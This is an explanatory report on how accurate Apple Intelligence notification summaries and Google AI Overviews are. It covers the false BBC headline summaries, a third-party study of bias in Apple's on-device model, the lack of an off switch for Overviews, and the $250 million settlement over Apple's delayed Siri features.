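# Apple Intelligence summaries and Google AI Overviews: how reliable they are and whether they are commercial products

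## What the features are and what "commercial product" can mean

Apple Intelligence is Apple's set of AI features for its recent iPhones, iPads and Macs. One of them, the notification summary, condenses several alerts from one app into a short line. Google's AI Overviews are answers to web searches, written by Google's Gemini model and shown with the search results alongside links to web pages. Google opened Overviews to users in the United States in May 2024, after twelve months as an opt-in experiment. Apple introduced notification summaries late that year with iOS 18.1, a version of the iPhone's operating system.

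Apple Intelligence summaries and Google AI Overviews were added to products that people already used every day. Both have since shown false statements under trusted names, Apple's in a BBC news alert and Google's on its own search page. Nobody buys either feature separately, so it is not obvious in what sense they are products.

### Language models, accuracy and grounding

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text by predicting what comes next. Its size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Prediction favours plausible text, which is often true, but it includes no check of the finished sentence against the facts. Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination when neither its sources nor the facts support it.

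The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first fetches documents relevant to the question and the model then writes its answer from them. This reduces the risk but does not remove it. The fetched page may be wrong or meant as a joke. The model may also drop a "not" or combine details from pages about two people with the same name.

Checking such an answer takes two tests, which can give different results. Accuracy is whether a statement is true, and grounding is whether the pages cited for it support it. Suppose an answer says "The Danube flows through Vienna" and links to an article on Viennese coffee houses that never mentions the river. The statement is true but ungrounded, and a reader who follows the link cannot confirm it. A statement can also be grounded but false, as when an answer gives a castle's entrance fee as 8 euros and links to the castle's own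 website, which still lists 8 euros after the price has risen to 12.

### How Apple condenses a stack of alerts

When an app sends a long notification, or several that pile up, a language model writes a shorter version, which the phone shows in place of the originals. According to Apple's *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad*, summaries appear in italics, and tapping one opens the full text. Summaries have no citations, so readers can check them only against the original alerts, which contain little information themselves. A news alert is already a headline that leaves out most of the story, and the model shortens it further.

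The device itself generates the notification summaries. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, understood the early summaries to come from Apple's own model of about 3 billion parameters. In June 2026 Apple announced a third generation of its models, built in collaboration with Google. Two of the five run on the device, one with 3 billion parameters and the other with 20 billion. The larger model is far too big for a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps it in slower flash storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion parameters, chosen to suit the request. Reading from flash storage is too slow to change this selection with every word, so the software makes it once per request and revises it only occasionally. Only Apple's most capable devices can run the larger model, and Apple did not say in its announcement whether either model produces notification summaries.

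Running the model on the phone keeps private messages off Apple's servers. The customer has also already paid for the chip that does the work, so each extra summary costs Apple almost nothing. However, the model has to be small to run on a phone.

Apple's published tests show that the small model has improved, but they don't measure how often it makes errors, so it could still get many alerts wrong. Apple's graders compared answers from the new 3-billion-parameter model with those of its 2025 predecessor on truthfulness and other qualities. They preferred the new model on 45.6 percent of prompts and the old one on 23.3 percent, and had no preference on nearly a third. Apple also published results for synthetic voices and dictation, but none for notification summaries.

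### How Google writes an Overview

Google begins with the search itself. Its software breaks the question into several narrower searches, a step that Google calls "query fan-out". A question about taking a cat to Portugal by train might become separate searches on entry rules, vaccinations and the railway's policy on pets. Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google Search, explained on a company podcast that these searches run in parallel and that the results then go into one generated answer, as Search Engine Journal reported. The writing falls to a customised version of Gemini. In Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the company describes this model as working together with its ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. (AI Mode is a separate, chatbot-like part of Google Search that users open themselves.)

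Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, class the system as close to retrieval-augmented generation, unlike a chatbot that answers from its training. They also tested Google's statement that Overviews rest on "top web results" and found that 29.8 percent of the websites cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. The researchers interpret this as evidence of a selection mechanism separate from Google's ranking. Fan-out may explain much of the gap, since a search on railway pet policies will turn up pages that the original question did not. Either way, readers cannot assume that an Overview's sources are the links listed below it.

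Most searches produce no Overview. Google explains in *AI features and your website*, a page for site owners, that it shows Overviews only when its systems find that they add something to ordinary search results, and that they often do not appear. Google also tries not to show them for dangerous or highly sensitive topics, and may leave them out for breaking news. It does not publish the thresholds, so Xu and colleagues measured the trigger rate, the share of searches on which an Overview appears, by running searches themselves. Over 40 days in March and April 2026 they ran 55,393 trending searches from a location in Virginia, and 13.7 percent brought up an Overview. The rate was 64.7 percent for searches phrased as questions and 9.5 percent for the rest. Trending searches are not representative of everything people look up, so the overall rate could be quite different for ordinary use. It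 is harder to attribute the gap between questions and keywords to the choice of searches, and the gap means that people who type full questions see far more machine-written answers than people who type two or three words.

Google has argued since the launch that this design largely protects Overviews from hallucination. Liz Reid, then head of Search, wrote in *AI Overviews*, a company post from May 2024, that they "generally don't 'hallucinate'" and that errors usually have other causes, such as a misread query. Google's claim is plausible if hallucination means invention from nothing. But if it means any statement that neither the sources nor the facts support, it includes answers that garble a good page, and fetching pages first doesn't guarantee against such errors. Google's public help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, states more bluntly that Overviews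 "can and will make mistakes".

### Who sees them, and who can switch them off

Google reported in July 2025 that Overviews had passed two billion monthly users. *Explaining AI Overviews* (2026), from the search-advertising trade publication PPC Land, reports that the feature had reached 200 countries by May 2025. France, the notable exception, followed on 22 July 2026. Google's help page lists more than 90 languages and describes the feature as available to all users in the places it lists. Overviews appear in search results without users having to sign up.

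Users cannot turn off AI Overviews either. Google confirms this on its help page, where it calls Overviews "a core Google Search feature." After searching, users can select the Web filter, which reduces the page to text links. *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search* (Corbett, 2026) describes two workarounds that avoid much of the AI material but not all of it.

A dispute with schools tested this policy in November 2026. New York and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, had restricted students' use of generative AI that September. Google then announced that it would turn off Gemini and its search tools by default in schools and let administrators turn each one back on, but it offered no setting for search without AI. Students at schools that ban AI would therefore lose Google Search. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated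 Press report, quotes Google's vice president for education, Chris Phillips, as saying, "Search and AI are deeply integrated." *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that parents and teachers were frustrated and guessing at the company's motives. Google maintained that schools were getting "more choice, not less". *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026) rejects that claim because Google left out the option schools wanted.

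By mid-November, the Los Angeles school district, which has half a million students, had removed Overviews from searches on school devices anyway, probably with another company's software. Hiding Overviews is plainly possible, and Google's own Web filter does it too, though Phillips may well be right that Google uses AI throughout its search systems. The lack of an off switch therefore looks like a product decision rather than a technical limit. In the summer of 2026, under pressure from Britain's competition regulator, Google did introduce a setting that lets website owners withdraw their pages from Overviews.

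Apple's feature reaches fewer people than Google's AI Overviews and gives them more control. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 (released in September 2026), Apple Intelligence works only on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max and on the iPhone 16 and later models. Many phones that run iOS 27 therefore don't have it. iPads need a similarly recent chip, and not every Mac has the feature. Users can turn off all summaries, or only those for particular apps, under Notifications in the Settings app. Mac users have the same two options.

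Default settings matter more than menu options, though, because many people never open the menu. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* reported that, in that beta of the previous system, turning on Apple Intelligence also turned on summaries for every installed app that could send notifications. Someone who turned it on for help with writing emails would therefore have got summarised notifications too. The iOS 27 guide has users choose which notifications to summarise, but it does not give the default setting.

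### Four questions inside one

People who ask whether these features are commercial products usually mean one of four things.

1. Does the feature bring in money? Google sells advertising around Overviews, and in some countries inside them. Apple charges nothing for summaries, so any return has to come from people who buy a newer device.
2. Do users choose it? Leaving a feature on counts as a choice of sorts, provided that the user knows about the switch. Where there is no switch, continued use proves very little.
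3. Does the firm present it as finished? Apple's support page for iOS 18 described Apple Intelligence as "available in beta", the usual label for software still under test, and told users to check important information. Google treats Overviews as a standard part of Search and attaches a warning about mistakes.
4. Does the firm answer for its errors? It might correct them, withdraw the feature, or pay damages. Courts in Germany have begun to rule on that last possibility for Overviews.

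A free map app shows how the answers can differ. Suppose it comes with the phone and earns money from shops that pay to stand out on the map. The phone's owner did not choose the app but can install another. The company offers it as a finished tool, not a test version. If the app sends a driver down a closed road, the terms of use leave the driver no claim against the company for the delay. Two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the app is a commercial product, because they weigh the revenue and the company's lack of responsibility differently.

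Apple and Google differ on some of the points in the list, so a verdict on one company does not apply to the other. Google earns money directly from the page where an Overview appears and does not let readers turn Overviews off, while Apple earns nothing directly from its summaries and lets readers turn them off.

### Unfinished technology or ordinary feature

Critics hold that both companies added an unfinished technology to products people already relied on, and left the public to find the faults. After a false BBC alert in December 2024, Willison argued that it is "not responsible" to have a language model summarise headlines without human review. TechRadar's *I've disabled this iOS 26 Apple Intelligence feature* saw promise in the summaries but concluded, a full version of the system later, that the feature "just isn't ready". Critics of Google complain mainly about scale. David Bader,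 a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) that the number of people reached should worry everyone more than the accuracy rate, because errors carry the authority of the most trusted search engine. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a risk assessment from an American organisation concerned with children and media, adds that young users are left to judge sources while they are still learning how. Willison's argument is persuasive for news but weaker for a busy group chat, where a clumsy summary does little harm. Bader's argument alone would count against any widely used reference work, since all of them spread some errors, so it needs a comparison with what people would have read without the Overview.

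Apple and Google present these as normal features that people like, paid for by phone sales or advertising, as spelling correction and map results are. In the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026), chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, told investors that people "love" AI Overviews and AI Mode and come back to Search more. Revenue from search and related advertising grew 19 percent that quarter and, according to his remarks for the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 17 percent the next. Google also reports that people who use Overviews are more satisfied with their results. Apple makes the more modest argument that a summary lets a person scan a crowded screen for the key details, with the original one tap away. These arguments are a fair answer to the objection that a free feature cannot be a serious product, but they are weaker evidence that users want the feature. The revenue figures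 cover all of Google's search advertising, not just Overviews, and a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, which PPC Land describes, found no measurable difference in satisfaction. Google also decides when an Overview appears, so more frequent visits to Search do not by themselves show that people want Overviews.

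## Apple's notification summaries

Public criticism of Apple's summaries began within weeks of their release, and most of it concerned news. A news app sends unrelated headlines, whereas the messages in a group chat share a subject. The software shortens the headlines and joins them into a single line, separated by semicolons.

### Four false alerts

On 21 November 2024 an iPhone condensed three alerts from the New York Times app into one summary that began "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the arrest of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister. He had not been arrested. A journalist at ProPublica, an American investigative website, pointed out the mistake on the social network Bluesky with a screenshot. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot, and the New York Times declined to comment.

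Apple Intelligence reached Britain in December. According to TechSpot, the error that made the feature notorious came 48 hours later. On 13 December some BBC News app users saw a summary that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the murder of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, and he was alive in a Pennsylvania prison. The other two items in the summary, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate.

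The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes two more false alerts, both from 3 January 2025. Littler, a darts player, had won his semi-final the night before, but a summary on the BBC News app reported that he had won the world championship before he had played the final. Within hours, some users of the BBC Sport app read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish and had made no such announcement. The story behind the alert was apparently about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a Brazilian player who is openly gay. The same summary correctly treated Littler as a finalist, in an item about his opponent in the coming final.

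### How nineteen words became four

The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* later printed the alert behind the Mangione error. It began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court". The rest covered his fight against extradition to New York and invited readers to follow the story live.

Headlines leave out the small words that show how the other words fit together. The phrase "CEO shooting suspect" doesn't show who shot whom. People who had followed the news knew that the CEO was the victim and Mangione the accused. The killing was only days old, so Apple's model could not have learned about it in training and had only the headline to go on.

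Apple has never explained the error, but this reconstruction accounts for every word of the summary. A four-word version of the headline needs a verb, and "in angry outburst" doesn't contain one. The most obvious candidate nearby is "shooting". With Mangione as the subject, "shoots" needs an object, and the only other person in the headline, the CEO, has already been dropped. "Himself" completes the sentence grammatically. The reconstruction also accounts for the summary's omission of the actual news, which was the outburst and the extradition fight.

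The summary covers three stories, including the ones on Syria and South Korea, in nineteen words, the same number as the first BBC alert alone.

The Netanyahu and Littler errors are simpler, because both summaries became false by leaving something out. One dropped the word "warrant", and the other dropped the fact that the match was only a semi-final. The Nadal summary seems to have added a name. Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence caught spewing false news headlines again* reports that neither "Rafael" nor "Nadal" appears anywhere in the BBC's article. The model works from the alert, not the article, so the name could still have been in the alert, but the model most likely replaced a little-known player's name with a very famous one and kept "Brazilian" from the real story.

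Better models might make fewer of these mistakes, but *AI summaries reactivated*, from the German technology site heise online, notes that they would still have only the alert to work from. Opening the app or the linked article for more detail could prevent many errors, but heise considered this technically difficult to reconcile with Apple's privacy promises. A commentary quoted on Michael Tsai's blog (2025) suggested a more modest fix, treating related notifications, such as messages in one thread, differently from unrelated ones, such as BBC headlines. This makes sense because messages in a thread share people and a subject, so a summary can merge them without much risk, whereas headlines from one publisher share only the publisher.

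### Whose words they seemed to be

The false Mangione item appeared under the BBC News name and logo because the phone shows a summary under the app that sent the original alerts. Apple marked it as machine-written only with a small icon, an arrow with two lines of text, as heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* describes. A user who did not know the symbol had no reason to think anyone but the BBC had written the summary. Tapping it would have opened the original alerts, but few people tap an alert to check whether the broadcaster sent it.

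Apple wrote the sentence, but an error in it could damage the BBC's reputation. Publishers could not prevent this. Geoffrey Fowler, technology columnist at the Washington Post, found a summary that misreported his own paper's alerts, and wrote that news organisations "have no power over what iOS does" to them, as Futurism's *Poisoned Apple* reports. Commentators disagreed about whether publishers should have that power. Commentary on Tsai's blog called for Apple to let apps opt out, or at least some classes of app, such as news. John Gruber, a longtime writer on Apple, agreed with the company's refusal and thought it could fix the problem by other means. Users' interest in controlling their own lock screens supports Gruber's position. But it is a reason to let users have alerts shortened, and a much weaker reason to show the shortened text as the publisher's own.

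### Complaints and suspension

The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024. Apple declined to comment at the time and first responded formally on 6 January 2025, more than three weeks after the Mangione alert. It said that the features were "in beta", that it was improving them with users' feedback, and that receiving summaries was optional. It promised a software update "in the coming weeks" that would make clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text.

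The statement did not satisfy Apple's critics. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, had already asked Apple to remove the feature, saying that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice". Vincent Berthier, the head of its technology desk, said that a clearer label "just transfers the responsibility to users". Britain's National Union of Journalists also called for the feature's removal. Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian, told the BBC that the product was "clearly not ready" and objected to its use of the news as a testing ground. Petros Iosifidis, a professor of media policy in London, had attributed the early release to pressure to reach the market first.

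Berthier was right about labels, because labelling a false sentence doesn't make it true. His argument about dice goes too far, since human editors also garble headlines now and then, and nobody takes this as a reason to abolish headlines. Whether a summariser should be used on news depends on how often it fails and who is harmed when it does, and Apple had published nothing on how often its summariser failed.

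In mid-January, after Fowler's complaint about the Washington Post alerts, Apple released test versions of iOS 18.3 that made summaries "temporarily unavailable" for every app in the App Store's News & Entertainment category. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called this a rare U-turn. By then journalists and users had also reported bad summaries of Sky News alerts. Reporters Without Borders said that the feature should not return until there was "zero risk" of a false headline. No language model can meet that condition, so this was in effect a demand for a permanent ban. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the BBC that firms had no systematic way to guarantee it "apart from human oversight", and human editors cannot check the summaries on every phone.

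Apple kept the summaries for all other apps. It began showing them in italics, with a beta label and a warning about possible mistakes, and let users turn them off from the lock screen, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*.

Summaries of private messages therefore continued, although they contained errors too. In one case described by heise, a summary turned an account of a hard hike into a suicide. Such a mistake could frighten a family far more than a premature darts result, but the news errors led to the suspension. The BBC has a press office and an audience of millions, and it could show that the text on the phone differed from what it had sent. Somebody who gets a false summary of a friend's message can tap it, read the original and perhaps post a screenshot, but usually takes it no further.

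### The return in iOS 26

Apple restored news summaries on 22 July 2025, in the fourth beta of iOS 26, and released them to the public that September. After updating, users saw a screen where they could turn on summaries for three categories: news and entertainment, communication and social apps, and all other apps. Anyone who turned on the first saw a red warning, which Miller quotes in *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information."

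iOS 26 added a permanent line reading "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" to news summaries, which also appeared in italics, according to 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. Summaries from other apps had only the italics. The first time the phone summarized a news app's alerts, it also showed a prompt with buttons to "Turn Off" the summaries or "Continue". Apple said it had improved the summaries as well, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), but it gave no figures.

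The new screen presents the feature as a choice, and for many people it was. But iDownloadBlog found automatic activation in the same test version. One account may describe an update on a phone that already had Apple Intelligence, and the other a first activation. If so, some people were clearly asked, while others had the feature turned on by default.

The permanent line was the most useful of these changes because it corrected the false attribution, the BBC's central complaint, on every news summary. The red warning is more explicit, since it describes the exact fault in the Mangione alert, but it appears in the settings, and a misleading summary may arrive months after the user reads the warning. Following its advice also defeats the purpose of the feature. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* points out that reading the original is the only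 sure way to check a summary, and doing so saves no time. The post also concedes that human headlines sometimes contradict their stories.

Apple also kept the beta label. In iOS 26 the same settings screen had a second notice, quoted in SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*: "This is a beta feature. Summaries may contain errors." People who join a beta test normally volunteer for it and expect faults. Apple put summaries into its standard releases, on phones it advertised largely on the strength of Apple Intelligence, and still described them as a test almost a year after launch. The label is fairly good evidence that Apple did not regard the feature as finished. Apple had cited the beta status in its January 2025 answer to the BBC, but a firm cannot easily excuse a feature's errors as those of an experiment when it uses that feature to sell phones.

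The BBC had asked Apple not to bring the news summaries back, according to heise. Early results were odd but harmless. Heise cites a summary of five items from Apple's own News app that read "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". All of it was true, but the first and last parts were close to meaningless.

A month after the release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* found no published complaints about the returned summaries, even though many more people now owned a phone that could run them. Its writer remembered about one wrong summary a week across all his apps in iOS 18 and none since the summaries returned. The models may well have improved, but publishers also have less reason to complain about a summary that carries Apple's name, which could also explain the lack of complaints. One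 user's memory can't show which explanation is right, particularly as he would remember only the errors he had noticed.

### Invented words, and the feature in iOS 27

A different kind of error, apparently made-up words, came to light in May 2026. *Is Apple Intelligence Making Up Words Now?* (kltechs, 2026), a repost of a Lifehacker article, described a Reddit user whose weather app had forecast "Imbixtent light rain for the hour". The user had seen "imbixtent" three times. One commenter reported "flemulating", and another had twice seen "stricively" instead of "strictly".

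A language model can invent a word because it writes in fragments, many of them shorter than a word, which don't have to combine into a word in the dictionary. One commenter supposed that the model invents a blend when it cannot shorten a phrase any further. "Intermittent" would suit the weather, but the user did not share the original alert, so the theory is untested. Lifehacker's writer had found a single post, with two commenters who described similar cases, and guessed that the fault affected a small fraction of users.

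Readers can see at once that a made-up word is an error, so it does less harm than a false headline such as "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", which did not look like an error. One user got "imbixtent" three times and another got "stricively" twice. This repetition suggests a fault that recurs under certain conditions, which Apple could presumably reproduce and fix.

Apple (2026) announced the next version of Apple Intelligence in June. The announcement lists many changes, including to photos, browsing, passwords and calls, but none to notification summaries. The closest change is in the Home app, which now treats related alerts from household devices as one activity and sends a single notification that updates as things happen. This is easier than summarizing headlines because the alerts all concern the same event in the same house.

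iOS 27 still includes the summaries. The instructions for them in Apple's user guide do not call the feature a beta or warn about errors. In its June announcement, Apple used the word "beta" for the rebuilt Siri instead, the first new feature listed in Christoffel (2026), *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27*. This does not show that Apple now considers summaries finished, because the guide may omit what a settings screen displays. In August, a month before iOS 27 came out, news summaries still had their red warning, according to Pearl (2026), *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*.

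Pearl wrote mainly about a Wall Street Journal report that Apple was discussing licences with news publishers so that Siri could give up-to-date answers. Such deals could give Apple's models whole articles, which the notification software lacks. They would also give publishers a contract and some say over how their work is used. But the reported talks concerned Siri, and BBC alerts on the lock screen would still be as short as before.

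### Why screenshots cannot supply an error rate

Apple appears to have published no error rate for its notification summaries. The post that introduced its first models describes tests for helpfulness and unintended harm, but neither those tests nor the 2026 preference scores measure how often summaries on people's phones are false. Apple lets users report bad summaries, but when the BBC covered the false alerts in January 2025, Apple had not disclosed how many reports it had received.

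The remaining evidence is the screenshots, which give a misleading error rate. The four best-known images, of the Netanyahu, Mangione, Littler and Nadal summaries, contain eleven news items, four of which are false. The resulting error rate of 36 percent is worthless as an estimate of how often the summaries are wrong, because people shared these images for their errors and don't post accurate summaries.

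Counting the screenshots doesn't reveal the error rate either, because nobody knows how many summaries the phones produced. Suppose ten million phones each produce ten summaries a day. If one in a thousand is false, users receive 100,000 false summaries daily. If one in ten thousand is false, they receive 10,000. A few dozen screenshots on social media would be consistent with either error rate.

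Reported errors also undercount false summaries, because people notice one only if it is absurd, they already know the facts, or they open the original. People are likely to check "Netanyahu arrested" because it would be enormous news. A summary that moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, or credits a remark in a group chat to the wrong person, may pass unnoticed, and these ordinary errors could easily outnumber the famous ones.

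Other people usually cannot reproduce an error that one user sees. The BBC noted that most summaries are probably unique, because each phone summarizes whichever alerts have accumulated on it, and users of the BBC's sport app follow different teams. Two people who receive the same BBC alert may therefore see different summaries, one right and one wrong. Screenshots seldom include the original text and are easy to fake.

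Researchers could measure the error rate without Apple's help by recording every alert and summary for several weeks on a number of phones with ordinary apps installed, then having people compare the two without knowing in advance which summaries were wrong. No published study seems to have done this. The closest thing to a rate is the 9to5Mac writer's one error a week, but the writer didn't give the total number of summaries. One error a week would be about 3 percent for someone who gets five summaries a day and under 1 percent for someone who gets twenty.

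### The AI Forensics test

The largest outside test of Apple's summaries measured bias rather than general accuracy. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, published it on 12 February 2026. Its researchers built an app on Apple's Foundation Models framework, which gives outside developers access to the language model on the device. The app let them feed the model thousands of texts and record its output, so they knew both the original texts and the number of attempts.

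AI Forensics' project page, *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), gives the main results, and The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* adds details of the design.

| Test | Texts | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 200 invented news stories in four versions, each summarised ten times (8,000 summaries) | Mentioned the person's ethnicity in 53% of summaries for White people, 64% for Black, 86% for Hispanic and 89% for Asian people |
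| First names | 200 real BBC headlines | Kept women's first names in 80% of summaries and men's in 69% |
| Jobs | 70,000 texts about two people with different jobs and an ambiguous pronoun | Tied the pronoun to one person in 77% of cases, and 67% of those followed gender stereotypes |
| Social groups | 900 ambiguous texts on eight subjects, including religion, disability and age | Invented a link in 15% of cases, and 72% of those followed stereotypes |

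Press accounts, including The Decoder's, report a total of more than 10,000 summaries. That is hard to reconcile with a jobs test of 70,000 scenarios, unless the total excludes that test. The project page gives the sizes of the separate tests as 200, 70,000 and 900, so those are the figures to rely on.

The ethnicity result concerns omissions rather than false statements. Every story named the person's ethnicity, and the stories were otherwise the same, but the model dropped "White" almost half the time and "Asian" about one time in nine. A summary may reasonably leave out ethnicity, and each one could be accurate on its own, but a reader who saw thousands of them would still get a skewed picture of whose ethnicity matters.

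The jobs test did find false, or at least unsupported, statements. If a message mentions a surgeon and a nurse and then says that "she" was late, a faithful summary would leave open which of them was late. Apple's model named one in 77 percent of such cases. Two-thirds of its choices matched the stereotype, compared with about half if it had chosen at random. Overall, about 52 of every 100 summaries of ambiguous texts gave a stereotyped answer, 25 gave the opposite answer, and 23 left the question open. Even an unbiased model that guessed this often would give many people wrong information about who did what.

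Some of the social examples are offensive. One text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and a positive test result, without specifying which client it belonged to. The summary attributed the result to the gay client. Another text said that one of two panellists did not know the subject, and the summary identified that person as the panellist of short stature.

For comparison, AI Forensics put the same social scenarios to Gemma3-1B, a Google model about a third the size of Apple's. Gemma invented a link in 6 percent of cases, and 59 percent of those links were stereotyped. For Apple's model, the figures were 15 and 72 percent. Out of 900 texts, that is roughly 97 stereotyped inventions from Apple's model and 32 from Google's. A small model can therefore make this error less often than Apple's does. This does not show that Gemma would write better summaries, because a model that copies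 more of the original will invent less but may also be less useful on a lock screen.

### Were the texts unfair?

AppleInsider, which covers Apple, says the study's biggest flaw is that the researchers wrote the job and social texts to be ambiguous, while real messages may seldom be. AI Forensics acknowledges this limitation and describes its scenarios as "synthetic constructions" rather than natural notifications.

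The objection is right that the headline figure of 77 percent is not the share of real messages that Apple's software garbles. Most messages name the person they mean, or come from someone whose circumstances the reader knows. Estimating the everyday rate would require multiplying that figure by the share of messages that are ambiguous in this way, which nobody has measured.

This objection is weaker against the other findings. Every story in the ethnicity test stated the ethnicity outright, and the gap between groups still appeared. Gemma invented links less than half as often as Apple's model on the same social texts, so the difficulty of the texts cannot explain the difference. Ambiguous phrases also appear in headlines every day. The BBC's "CEO shooting suspect", for example, leaves the reader to work out who did what to whom. AppleInsider itself adds that hundreds of millions of devices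 use Apple Intelligence, so even a rare fault could affect a considerable number of people.

A more serious difficulty is that AI Forensics tested the model through Apple's developer framework. AppleInsider judged that the results closely match what users of third-party messaging apps might see, but Apple has said that it tunes its models specifically for summarising notifications, and the framework may not use that tuned version. Apple's own notification summaries could therefore be better or worse than those in the study. Apple could settle this by running the same texts through the notification feature.

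The study also tested a model that Apple has since replaced. In its June 2026 post on the third generation, Apple promises to work against stereotypes and reports "significant progress" on its responsible-AI principles, but it reports no results from a similar test. The texts and method already exist, so AI Forensics or anyone else with a developer account could repeat the experiment on iOS 27.

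## Apple's delayed Siri features

While Apple was repairing its notification summaries, it was also failing to finish the part of Apple Intelligence it had advertised most prominently, a new version of its voice assistant, Siri. Apple announced in June 2024 that the new Siri would draw on the messages, emails and other information on a person's phone, understand what was on the screen, and take action inside apps. One example on Apple's website was the request "Send the email I drafted to April and Lilly". Siri would work out which email the user meant and which app it was in, then send it.

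### Advertised in September, postponed in March

Apple usually announces features in the summer and releases them in the autumn with the year's new phones. In 2024, the iPhone 16 went on sale in September, but the first parts of Apple Intelligence, including notification summaries, came out on 28 October. Image tools and integration with the chatbot ChatGPT followed on 11 December, but neither update included the new Siri.

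Apple advertised the new Siri features before releasing them, including in a video that showed the actor Bella Ramsey using them. Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, quotes a timeline in which the advertisements had run for several months when Apple postponed the features and withdrew the advertisements in March 2025. Someone who bought an iPhone 16 at launch for these features therefore had the phone for about six months before learning that they had no firm release date.

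In interviews that June, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the company delayed the features because its working version wasn't reliable enough across the very wide range of things people might ask.

### The "available now" claims

The National Advertising Division, which the American advertising industry set up in 1971 to police itself, examined Apple's claims on its own initiative. It recommends changes but does not impose fines. Its *Final Decision* (2025) concerned a web page where Apple described image tools, the ChatGPT link, a feature that puts urgent notifications first, and the new Siri under the heading "Available Now". The Division judges an advertisement by its overall impression, and it concluded that readers would expect all of these features to come with the iPhone 16, but none did. The notification feature did not arrive until 31 March 2025.

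Apple replied that it had told customers about the timing. A footnote led to small print at the bottom of the page, where Apple wrote that some features would come "in software updates in the coming months". Press releases and a support page listed the features already available. The Division rejected this argument because the footnotes were too far from the claims, the press releases and support page were not linked to the claims, and small print cannot contradict a headline.

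The National Advertising Division found that Apple's page had wrongly given the impression that the new Siri came with the phone. By then Apple had added a bold line under each Siri claim stating that the feature was still in development, and the Division accepted this wording. Apple permanently withdrew its "More Personal Siri" commercial during the inquiry, so the Division did not rule on the most serious accusation, that the video showed buyers something their phones could not do. Apple disagreed with the findings on features that had since arrived but promised to follow the recommendations, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025).

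### The $250 million settlement

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in a federal court in California on 19 March 2025, and the court combined seven similar cases with his. The plaintiffs argued that they had paid more for their phones than they would have without the Siri advertising. Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, but the two sides agreed on a settlement in principle in December 2025, before the court ruled. They signed the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) on 5 May 2026. Apple will pay $250 million and admits no wrongdoing.

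The settlement covers people living in the United States who bought either of the two iPhone 15 Pro models, or any model of the iPhone 16 (the cheaper 16e included), in that country between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, and not for resale. Buyers must also show that they expected a Siri feature when they bought the phone and did not receive it. They have until 21 December 2026 to claim.

The standard payment is $25 per phone, but it could rise to as much as $95 depending on how many people claim. The lawyers may ask for up to $70 million, and administration and other costs will take about $6 million, which would leave roughly $174 million for about 37 million eligible phones. TidBITS (2026), an Apple newsletter, calculates that about 7 million claims, or 19 percent of the phones, would bring the payment down to $25, while about 1.8 million would raise it to $95. *What is the Apple Siri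 settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in November that claimants would probably get at least $61.06. That would mean claims for fewer than 8 percent of the phones. In three earlier Apple settlements that the lawyers list for comparison, the claim rate was between 2.6 and 3.6 percent.

Judge Noël Wise gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026. She noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that approval was not a finding of liability. Five of the plaintiffs had asked for separate groups because some buyers' claims were worth much more than others, but she rejected their objection because she considered the Siri features equally valuable on every eligible phone. The final hearing is on 24 February 2027, according to MacRumors' *Siri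 AI Settlement* (2026), and nobody receives money unless she approves the settlement then. An appeal would delay payment further.

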